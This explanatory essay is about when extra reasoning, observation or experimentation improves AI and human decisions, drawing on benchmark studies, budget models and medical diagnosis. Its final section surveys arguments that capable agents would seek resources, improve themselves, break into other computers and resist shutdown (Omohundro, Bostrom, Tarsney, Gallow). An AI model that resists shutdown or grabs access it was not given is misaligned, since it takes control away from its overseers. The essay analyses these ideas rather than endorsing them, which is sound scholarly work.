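Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results. On FrontierMath the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, while on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The misses are less independent than they look in a long list. If AI in general advances faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue will all be too low, so ten misses may reflect one mistake.

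People who extended the trend lines did better on technical questions, but the method doesn't work for everything that AI affects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, and roughly how much computing the largest training runs would use. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, which was smaller than expected, and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, which didn't happen. *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others, has been roughly right about the technology so far, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. They still compete with one another. Forecasters can extend the trend in past benchmark scores, but whether two governments will negotiate over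 AI depends on what each expects the other to do, and either may change course if it learns what the other has predicted.

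## Measuring what longer reasoning buys language models

Language models suit the two-curve test because an experimenter can hold the evidence fixed and change only the computation. The evidence is the prompt plus what training has stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Test-time reasoning is the computation the model does on a question before it answers.

The likely benefit of longer reasoning depends on how much of the answer the prompt and the weights already contain. A mathematics or programming problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, as does a planning problem that fully describes the starting position and allowed moves. Reasoning can't recover a rare fact, such as a minor official's birthday, if it isn't in the weights. A forecast depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. A question with a missing premise has no answer until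 somebody supplies the premise.

### Three ways to reason for longer

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish three ways to spend extra computation:

- The model can write one longer chain of reasoning. Many models have a setting for this, either a level of effort or a budget of tokens (words or parts of words). With other models, researchers can add the word "Wait" each time the model tries to finish.
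- The model can answer the same question many times independently. A rule then picks one answer, such as the most common one or the one that a checker rates highest.
- A program can search over unfinished chains, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. This can save computation, but if the program drops every chain that leads to the right answer, later work can't recover it.

An experimenter can plot the returns by running the whole procedure on many questions with a budget B, recording the average score G(B), and repeating this with larger budgets. The budget should include the checker's work. Each type of task needs its own curve, because an average over mixed tasks can hide the difference between a steep curve and a flat one. Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, so a curve can fall.

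With repeated answers, it helps to plot how often at least one is right. If each answer to a question has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, 20 independent answers have an 88% chance of including at least one correct answer. But the user receives only one answer, so the benefit depends on whether the selection rule picks a correct one.

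### When the prompt contains the answer

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, used puzzles that can be solved from the prompt alone. Each prompt lists between 3 and 16 on-off variables and the results of several trials. Two of the variables determine the outcome by a known rule, such as "on if exactly one of the two is on", and the model must find that pair. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs, and a trial with two possible outcomes can at best halve the candidates, so identifying the pair takes at least seven trials. Every prompt includes enough trials to single out one pair, so an ideal reasoner would always be right.

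DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, stayed nearly perfect at every problem size. DeepSeek V3, which lacks that training, did worse on the "exactly one" rule as the number of variables grew. When the researchers made V3 answer without reasoning, its accuracy quickly fell to chance or to zero. All of these errors are part of the computation gap.

Hariri and colleagues found a similar result on harder problems from competition mathematics. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, answer 186 problems 80 times each at three levels of effort. Another language model then rated the answers without seeing the solutions.

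| Reasoning effort | At least one of 80 answers was right | The top-rated answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| Medium | 91.9% | 75.8% |
| High | 93.5% | 81.7% |

Moving from low to high effort raised the accuracy of the top-rated answer by about 24 points. The difference between the columns is also a computation gap, because the model had already written a correct answer that the checker failed to choose. Accuracy might have risen further with a higher token limit, since 16% of the high-effort responses reached the limit of 81,920.

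A bad rule for choosing among many answers can be less accurate than taking a single answer. On another set of 120 problems, the model with the best single answers was right 75.6% of the time. When it gave 80 answers to each problem, at least one was right on 91.7% of the problems. The most common answer was right on 78.3%, but the answer with the highest average word probability was right on only 65.8%.

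Choosing is much easier when a machine can check the answer. Tests can expose a faulty program, and Lean can check a proof. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that Lean had checked Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A planner with a complete description of its problem, such as AlphaZero playing chess, also has nothing to look up.

### Recalling rare facts

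Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without search or other tools, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used three benchmarks:

- SimpleQA (800 questions) asks for single facts, such as who won a particular award in 2010.
- FACTS Parametric (600 questions) covers things that ordinary users want to know.
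- FRAMES (824 questions) often requires combining facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died.

The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure, and counted each response as right, wrong or "I don't know".

Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change on any benchmark. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, then nothing at high effort, though it used more than twice as many tokens. The main exceptions were the Gemini 2.5 models, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA, but their smallest budgets had often cut the reasoning short.

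The number of wrong answers often rose with more reasoning. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously answered with "I don't know". One question was about the year a computer scientist became a fellow of the AI association AAAI, which was 1993. With more effort, the model's answer went from "maybe in 2005" to a fairly confident 2005, after it made up recollections of a list of fellows.

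An accuracy score doesn't show whether longer reasoning has led a model to give more wrong answers instead of leaving questions unanswered. Suppose a model answers 50 questions out of 100, getting 20 right and 30 wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 75 and it still gets 20 right, its accuracy remains 20%, but the number of wrong answers rises to 55.

The first few hundred tokens were much more useful than the later ones. GPT-5 scored 20.1% on SimpleQA with no reasoning tokens and 41.4% with an average of 477, so its weights must have held many facts that it couldn't produce without reasoning. On FRAMES it rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, partly because without reasoning it had declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing on SimpleQA but went from 8.3% to 17.0% on FRAMES. Its weights probably held few of the individual facts that SimpleQA tests,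 but reasoning helped it combine the facts they did hold.

### Why computing can't recover an arbitrary fact

Zhao and colleagues explain the flat part of the curve with a simple model of arbitrary facts. A fact is arbitrary if it answers a question with m equally likely answers and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. An example is a person's birthday, if the training data never mentions it.

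1. The training data contain nothing about the date, so the weights contain nothing about it either.
2. The model's reasoning depends only on the prompt, the weights and some random choices, and none of these carries information about the date.
3. The final answer depends only on that reasoning and the prompt, so it carries no information about the date.

The model therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, whether it writes ten tokens or ten million.

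The weights may instead contain partial information. Let A be the true answer, W the weights, T everything the model writes while reasoning, and R its final answer. By the data-processing inequality,

I(A;R) ≤ I(A;T) ≤ I(A;W).

Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this into a minimum error rate. With information measured in bits,

chance of error ≥ 1 − (I(A;W) + 1) / log₂ m.

The formula gives a lower bound on the error rate, and the actual rate can be much higher. For a birthday, log₂ m is about 8.5. If the weights contain no information about the date, the bound is 88%, while the true error rate is 99.7%. If they contain only the month, I(A;W) is about 3.6 bits and the bound falls to 46%, but even the best guess would be wrong about 97% of the time.

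Few real questions have completely arbitrary answers. Some answers are much more common than others, so a guess can do well. Other answers follow from several known facts, as in the Pink Floyd question, and reasoning can help if the weights contain all of those facts.

The theorem also doesn't show how close a particular model is to its ceiling. A flat curve may be due to a poor method rather than a missing fact. Zhao and colleagues partly tested this by having five models answer each question up to 15 times and taking the most common response. Most gained little or no accuracy, though Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4 points on SimpleQA. Because neither longer reasoning nor repeated answering helped much, missing information is more likely to be the cause. But a majority vote would still miss a right answer that a model gives only occasionally.

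### A teaching exam with both kinds of question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, collected 10,012 questions from American, Chinese and Indian teaching exams. In September 2026 they reported results for Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the model's score by 26.1 points on American mathematics questions but lowered it by 2.1 points on Chinese questions about teaching principles, even though it lengthened the model's responses slightly more on the Chinese questions.

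Missing information can't by itself explain a drop in the model's score after more reasoning. If the model lacked the relevant facts, it could have kept its first answer, so its score should have stayed about the same. A real drop would mean that the reasoning replaced good answers with worse ones. Missing facts could contribute indirectly if they led the model to invent support for a guess, as gpt-oss-20b did with the year 2005.

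The loss may also be too small to need an explanation. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and language models graded the written answers. On American questions about teaching principles, reasoning raised the same model's score by 0.9 points. Across several sizes of the related Qwen3.5 models, reasoning changed scores on teaching principles by −1.3 to +1.3 points. The safest conclusion is that reasoning made little difference.

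The results for Qwen3.6-35B also conflict. In the comparison by subject, reasoning helped in 18 of 20 groups, and both exceptions were Chinese. Yet in the overall results, the model's Indian score fell from 77.1% to 76.6% with reasoning. The two results can't both be right if they cover the same questions, so the 26.1-point gain needs confirmation too. Results from other models do support a substantial benefit outside teaching principles. For example, Qwen3.6-27B improved with reasoning from 86.9% to 95.7% on the full American exam and from 78.4% to 87.0% on the Indian one.

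Comparing models gives better evidence of missing information. Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a single accelerator chip, scored 100% on the American mathematics questions, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 95.7%. On Indian language questions it scored 82.0%, against 98.8% for the best of the larger models. We would expect this if the smaller model reasons well but has stored fewer facts about India and its languages. A question can therefore be information-limited for one model and easy for another.

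Researchers could find out what limits a model's performance on teaching principles by putting the relevant textbook passages in the prompt and testing the model again with reasoning on and off. Li and colleagues had experts classify 150 errors from each of three leading models, and gaps in subject knowledge were the largest category for all three. But the experts didn't compare errors made with and without reasoning.

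### Forecasts depend on the sources supplied

By the summer of 2026, the best forecasting bots performed about as well as professional forecasters, but the bots could look up current information. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) measured how much such information helps. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes its questions from a prediction market. For 100 events, they gave models news reports, market prices, both or neither.

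Forecasts were best with both prices and news, and worst with neither. Prices alone were nearly as good as both, probably because traders had already read the news. Adding news to prices mainly made forecast quality more consistent. News seemed to help more with politics than with sport or entertainment.

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) found that news could make forecasts worse. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 25 questions in each of six categories, both without news and with up to ten news extracts from before the question's date. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

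| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

With so few questions, each one changes a model's score by 4 points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The individual mistakes are more informative. One question asked whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model wrongly changed its answer to no. In other cases, models treated rumours as settled policy or gave recent headlines too much weight.

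An ideal reasoner wouldn't expect extra evidence to make its forecasts worse, so losses of this kind are part of the computation gap. GPT-5 used the news better than the averages suggest. It improved its Brier score in five of the six categories and improved its average from about 0.23 to 0.21. Models can also react too weakly to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found that small open-weight models changed their probabilities much less than human forecasters did after relevant news.

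These studies varied the evidence and didn't plot a single model's forecasting accuracy against how long it reasoned. Prophet Arena provides limited evidence on this, because every model received the same sources. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and Llama 4 Scout had 0.219, and with the same sources, that difference must come from their weights or their reasoning. On a five-point scale, a language-model judge gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same score for extracting evidence, but gave GPT-5 4.14 and Gemini 3.19 for combining it.

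### Noticing that something is missing

Suppose a shopper buys apples at 50 cents each, pays with a $10 note and asks how much change to expect. No calculation will give the answer, but a good reasoner can see the need to ask how many apples the shopper bought. *QuestBench* (2025) tests this skill with problems that leave out one necessary fact. The model has to pick the question whose answer would make the problem solvable.

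OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 91% of school mathematics problems, and on 98% when the problems were written as equations. It chose correctly on only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. The best planning score was 47%, from an early Gemini reasoning model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

The missing number in the apple problem is obvious, but in a logic problem with many unknowns, the model must compute which one would settle the conclusion. Reasoning can't supply the missing fact, but it may help identify it. GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, scored 27% on logic and 24% on planning. o1-preview scored well above that on both, although the two models also differ in training.

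Longer chains made several of the models in Zhao and colleagues' study less likely to say "I don't know", even though that should be easier than finding the right question. Repeated answers had the opposite effect. Taking the most common of 15 responses cut GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers by 8 percentage points. On SimpleQA, about three-quarters of the wrong answers it avoided became refusals, and the rest became correct. Wrong guesses probably varied from one attempt to the next, so a refusal could win the vote. A single long chain doesn't reveal this variation, because the model can keep returning to its first guess.

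Models differ widely in how well they identify the limits of their memory. Yang and colleagues asked several models about events from before their training data ended. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout claimed to remember events in every category, but nearly all its answers about politics and the weather were false.

### Reasoning about what to look up

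A search tool can make extra computation improve accuracy when it otherwise would not. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires tracking down obscure facts through several clues. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

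In the arbitrary-fact model, search raises the limit on the information in the final answer to what the weights and the searchable documents hold together. Reasoning helps a language model get closer to that limit by choosing what to look up. For example, one BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the title of a 1980s animated film. The clues are that a 2023 article discussed the film's allegorical theme and that the article's writer shares a name with a winner of a certain architecture medal. A language model that has never seen the article can still work out that a list of medal winners would narrow the search for the writer.

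Zhao and colleagues describe the questions with search as limited by computation, but they are also partly limited by information, because each search is an observation. In a longer run, the model can make more searches and also reason more about the results, so the 11.8-point gain may combine new evidence with better use of it. Other research on test-time computation has the same ambiguity. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both repeated answers and tool use under test-time scaling, so performance that rises with test-time scaling doesn't necessarily show that a model needed more time to think.

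Researchers could separate the two effects by putting every document that the longest run found into the prompt, turning off the search tool and varying only the length of the reasoning. If accuracy started near 53% and stayed there, the original gain came mainly from finding the documents. If it started near 41% and climbed, the model had needed more time to work out what the documents implied.

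## Dividing a budget between thinking, observing and experimenting

A language model with a search tool can spend its next dollar on another search or on more reasoning about the documents it has already found. A laboratory can likewise buy more measurements or more analysis. Estimating the value of a single observation or calculation isn't enough to decide how to divide a whole budget, because each purchase changes the value of the next.

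### Equal gains from the last unit of money

At the best split, the last dollar spent on each activity brings the same gain. Otherwise, moving a little money from the activity with the smaller gain to the one with the larger gain would improve the result.

Suppose a team wants to estimate some quantity, and its expected error is

error = 100/n + 25/k

for n observations at 4 each and k units of computation at 1 each. The budget is 100. One more observation lowers the error by about 100/n² and costs 4, so it gains 25/n² per unit of money. One more unit of computation gains 25/k². These are equal when n = k, and the budget then allows 20 of each. The error is 5 + 1.25 = 6.25. A team that bought 10 observations and 60 units of computation would have an error of 10.4, and so would a team that bought 24 and 4.

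The table shows the best split when one of the prices falls.

| Prices | Observations | Units of computation | Share spent on observation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 | 80% | 6.25 |
| Computation 100 times cheaper | 24 | 244 | 98% | 4.2 |
| Observation 100 times cheaper | 714 | 71 | 29% | 0.49 |

Cheaper computation helps only a little because limited computation accounted for just 1.25 of the original error. Even if computation were free, the team could afford only 25 observations, which leaves an error of 4. Part of the improvement to 4.2 comes from moving money from computation to observations, since a team that kept spending 20 on computation would have an error of 5.01.

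The large difference between the last two rows comes from the assumed numbers, and it would reverse for a problem where most of the error came from too little computation. The formula also lets the error fall to zero, but most real problems have some irreducible error. It assumes that every purchase helps a little, although some calculations are useless until they finish. It also leaves out time, and a team with plenty of money may still have to wait a season for a crop to grow.

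### Substitutes and complements

Observation and computation are substitutes when more of one lowers the gain from the other, and complements when it raises that gain. They are neither in the formula, because an extra observation lowers the error by the same amount whatever the value of k.

Thinking and experimenting tend to be substitutes when either could supply the same missing information. Suppose a simulation has a 60% chance of giving a wing's lift accurately enough, a wind-tunnel test has a 70% chance, and their failures are independent. The test adds 70 percentage points to the chance of success if there is no simulation, but only 28 points if there is one, because it then raises the chance from 60% to 88%.

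Observing and thinking are complements when the answer needs both, as when the commander needed a longer intercepted order and more codebreakers. The same two inputs can become substitutes as the amount of data grows. Extra letters make codebreaking more valuable until the ciphertext reaches its unicity distance. Well beyond that length, extra letters replace some of the codebreaking work.

### What an experiment adds

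More observations help less than the formula suggests if they all share the same bias. An experimenter changes something and records what follows, while a passive observer only records what happens anyway, so experiments can separate causes that usually occur together.

Suppose half the fields in a region are wet and yield 6 tonnes of wheat per hectare, and the other half are dry and yield 4. A certain fertiliser does nothing, but 80% of farmers with wet fields use it and only 20% of those with dry fields do. Fertilised fields then average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 tonnes, and the rest average 4.4. A researcher who knows only each field's yield and whether it was fertilised would conclude that the fertiliser adds 1.2 tonnes per hectare. Moisture is a confounder because it affects yield and is linked to fertiliser use. Surveying a million fields would only make the researcher more confident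 in the wrong figure. More computation couldn't correct it either, because a fertiliser that really added 1.2 tonnes could produce the same averages.

If the survey had recorded moisture, the researcher could remove the difference by calculation alone, comparing wet fields with wet and dry with dry. But this works only for confounders that the survey measured. Tossing a coin to decide which fields get fertiliser breaks the link with every confounder, known or unknown, and both groups then average about 5 tonnes.

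Experiments often cost more per case than surveys. Suppose it costs 1 to survey a field and 10 to run a trial on it. With either method, chance variation adds 40/n to the expected squared error, where n is the number of fields. The survey adds another 1.2² = 1.44, however many fields it covers.

| Budget | Squared error of survey | Squared error of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.84 | 4.00 |
| 250 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
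| 1,000 | 1.48 | 0.40 |

The survey is better on a small budget and the trial on a large one. To know whether their budget is above or below the point where the trial becomes better, here 250, the planner needs a rough idea of how strong the confounding is, and they can't get that from the survey.

### Choosing tests for a patient

Most medical tests, such as blood tests, are observations because they measure something without trying to change it. A doctor has to choose which tests to order and can think again after each result. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case this way.

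Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, described the design in an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters:

1. The system receives a summary of two or three sentences.
2. At each turn it asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the system asked for. If the file lacks a result, this model makes up a plausible one, so that a gap doesn't give the system a clue.
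4. Another language model compares the diagnosis with the published one. The cost is $300 per visit plus the estimated price of the tests.

In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diseases, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and a fifth checks the others' work.

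DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) gives accuracy and average cost per case for the October version. The physicians in the table could consult reference material.

| | Accuracy | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Physicians | about 36% | $4,725 |

Physicians without reference material scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

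The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they were mostly generalists working alone and would normally refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues add that none of the journal's patients were healthy, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. A simulation also doesn't show whether patients would do better. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system on triage in a Boston emergency department.

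Lifting the budget limit raised accuracy by 2.3 points and cost an extra $3,189 per case, or about $139,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That figure is very rough, because 2.3 points is only seven of the 304 cases. A hospital following the equal-gain rule would ask whether the same money could do more for patients elsewhere.

Nori and colleagues put the cost of running their model at about 15 cents a case, so thinking that avoids even one unnecessary test saves far more than it costs. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model first asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported this, and the correct diagnosis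 cost $795.

In that case computation substituted for tests, but the study also found signs that the two are complements. Among models working alone, the more accurate ones tended to spend more on tests. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models generated too few possible diagnoses, and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or ruled out the others.

Thinking between observations also saved money. On 56 cases, a version that asked one question or ordered one test at a time was right 83.9% of the time, the same as a version that made its requests in batches, but it spent $3,991 per case instead of $5,084. The error formula can't show this saving because it assumes the whole budget is spent at once. The researchers still used batches for their main results, partly because real patients would have to wait longer for results that came one by one.

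### Exploring when thinking has a cost

A doctor knows roughly what each test can reveal, but an agent in an unfamiliar setting has to learn what its actions do while also deciding how long to think about them. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) models this problem as a meta-Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (meta-BAMDP), which tracks the state of the world, the agent's beliefs about how the world works, and how far the agent's planning has got. A physical action can change the world and teach the agent something about it. A computational action changes only the planning, and subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward. The best policy maximises the expected total reward after these subtractions.

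They apply the framework to a row of slot machines, each of which pays 1 or nothing with a fixed but unknown probability. After α wins and β losses on a machine, the agent's estimate of that probability is (α + 1)/(α + β + 2). The agent assumes that after the last step it plans, it will stay with whichever machine looks best at that point.

Suppose machine A has paid out on two of three pulls, so its estimate is 3/5, and machine B is untried, so its estimate is 1/2. With ten pulls left, staying with A is worth 6. The agent can pay c to work out what would follow from trying B once. A win would raise B's estimate to 2/3, and the agent would stay with B. A loss would lower it to 1/3, and the agent would go back to A. Trying B is therefore worth

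0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 3/5) = 6.2.

The calculation changes the agent's choice, and by these estimates it is worth doing if c is below 0.2. With only two pulls left, trying B is worth 1.13 and staying with A is worth 1.2. The agent would choose A with or without the calculation, so it would only lose c by doing it.

Godara and Alemán prove that, for these machines, the best policy never includes a round of thinking that leaves the next choice unchanged. Most of the futures an agent could plan for never happen, and it can plan for the others when they arrive. If c is too high, the agent doesn't plan at all and keeps pulling A for as long as A looks better, so it may observe less and never learn that B gives higher rewards.

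The theorem depends on the agent being able to stop and think before any pull, which is possible because thinking in this model costs money but takes no time. Real thinking takes time, so a doctor who expects an emergency tonight may be right to plan for it this afternoon, even if the plan changes nothing before then.

### Do the returns to intelligence run out?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applied this kind of reasoning to intelligence in general in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Amodei asks which factors complement intelligence and become limiting when intelligence is very high. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page based on the essay, lists his five candidates: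 the time experiments take, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics.

The error formula has a limit of this kind, since even free computation leaves an error of 4. But Amodei also expects intelligence to get around most of the other limits over time, though not physical laws. In the example, the team might use its computation to design a cheaper instrument. If that cut the price of an observation from 4 to 1, the error would fall below that limit, to 2.25, before counting the cost of the design work.

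The AI researcher François Chollet makes a stronger claim in tweets quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimality bound. He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder", since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He thinks smart people are close to the bound but not at it. Machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of these from their tools.

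Nobody can expect to beat an ideal reasoner with the same evidence, so some bound must exist. How close people come to it varies by task. In the card experiments of Drugowitsch and his co-authors, imprecise inference lowered people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the diagnosis study, physicians could order the same tests as MAI-DxO but did far worse. Chollet could answer that the AI won by knowing more medicine, which is close to Nori and colleagues' own explanation, and that a team of specialists might have matched it. But if every advantage a machine has counts as memory or speed, his claim becomes very hard to test. How the advantage is classified also matters little to someone deciding how much computation to buy, because the benefit is the same either way.

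The bound also applies only to a fixed body of evidence. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who says the real limit is "contact with reality", because a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts without producing new ones. This is correct for calculation, and follows from the data-processing inequality. But a smarter reasoner can still gather more facts by choosing better what to look for, as in the hand sanitiser question.

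Smith accepts that individual intelligence may have diminishing returns, but argues that AI could transform the economy anyway. One reason he gives is that companies can run as many copies of an AI as they have computers for. More copies add computation, so they help most where observations aren't the limit. Smith notes that physical tasks would also need robots. Another reason is that AI may be able to use regularities too complicated for people to state or teach, which he calls "cloud laws". His main example is language. He suggests that economies and turbulent air might follow such laws too, but this is still a conjecture.

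His remaining reason concerns unwritten know-how. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says no single employee could explain how, because each knows different tricks. He imagines a rare-earth refinery that records everything its workers do, tries small changes suggested by an AI, and keeps the ones that work. The recordings would be passive observations, full of confounders, so its operators could learn which tricks matter only by trying them. Many trials would fail, and a working plant can run only a limited number at once, however quickly the AI suggests new ones.

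## Working out which resources a capable agent would seek

An AI that suggests trials faster than one refinery can run them would do better with a second refinery, or with the money to rent one. AIs with quite different goals could use that money too. Some researchers therefore argue that people can predict part of what a capable agent will try to get without knowing its ultimate goal.

### Means that serve many ends

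Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which are tendencies that remain unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A more efficient algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot has a reason to improve itself. Other people's computers would help too, so it has a reason to break into them. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not play any more games once it was off. He said that an agent can do more toward almost any goal with extra space, time, free energy and matter.

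The best-known form of this idea is the instrumental convergence thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He also expects agents to value many kinds of information because information, like cognitive enhancement, improves decisions. Cognitive enhancement narrows an agent's computation gap, information narrows its information gap, and the agent can use resources to get either.

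According to Bostrom, an agent may not want to know and think as much as possible. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence, and both knowledge and intelligence require time, storage and processing. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

### Why free information adds options

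In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the thesis that he can prove. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

Suppose two doors lead to outcomes A and B, and a coin toss has settled which door leads where. An agent that can't look gets a 50% chance of each outcome, whichever door it picks. An agent that looks first can get A for certain, B for certain or any mixture, including the original 50% chance of each if it ignores what it saw.

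In general, an agent can ignore free information and act as it would have without it, so the information never removes a lottery from the set it can choose from. Tarsney then considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome more likely than another to be the favourite and only complete indifference excluded. He proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely to choose the option with more lotteries. Good's theorem is the corresponding result for expected payoffs.

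He counts cognitive improvement as a way of gaining information when it lets an agent extract more from the evidence it already has, so the argument covers decisions limited by computation as well as those limited by information. Money, energy and computing power might help even more by raising the agent's chance of success at whatever it tries. Almost every agent would choose an option with that effect, but he admits that treating real resources this way involves "quite a bit of idealization".

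Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other nine. The other option lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3 in 12, leaving 1 in 12 for each of the rest. The table gives the best expected payoff for each of two agents.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
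|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Someone who doesn't know which kind they face can't predict the agent's choice. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can avoid this problem.

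He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find such power attractive unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or their prospects were already very good. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world where even the strongest agents have rivals.

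### When it is better not to know

An agent can ignore what it has learned, but other people may still react to the fact that it knows. A trader who receives confidential news about a company may lose the legal right to trade its shares. Doctors who run a drug trial often arrange not to know which patients are taking the drug, because knowing could bias how they judge the results.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes Sia, an imaginary superintelligence that wants only paperclips but would give some up to stay ignorant. A predictor that is never wrong has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that Sia would later hand one back, and none otherwise. The predictor will reveal its prediction before Sia makes that choice, unless Sia gives up 90 paperclips to prevent this.

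If Sia knows the prediction, handing back a paperclip only reduces its total, so it will refuse. The predictor will have foreseen this, so Sia will end up with nothing. If Sia doesn't know the prediction, evidential decision theory recommends handing one back, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. Giving up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction therefore leaves Sia with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. An agent that could commit in advance to handing one back would not need to give up the 90, and would finish with 99.

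### From useful to pursued

Gallow also objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and might not work. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the delivery.

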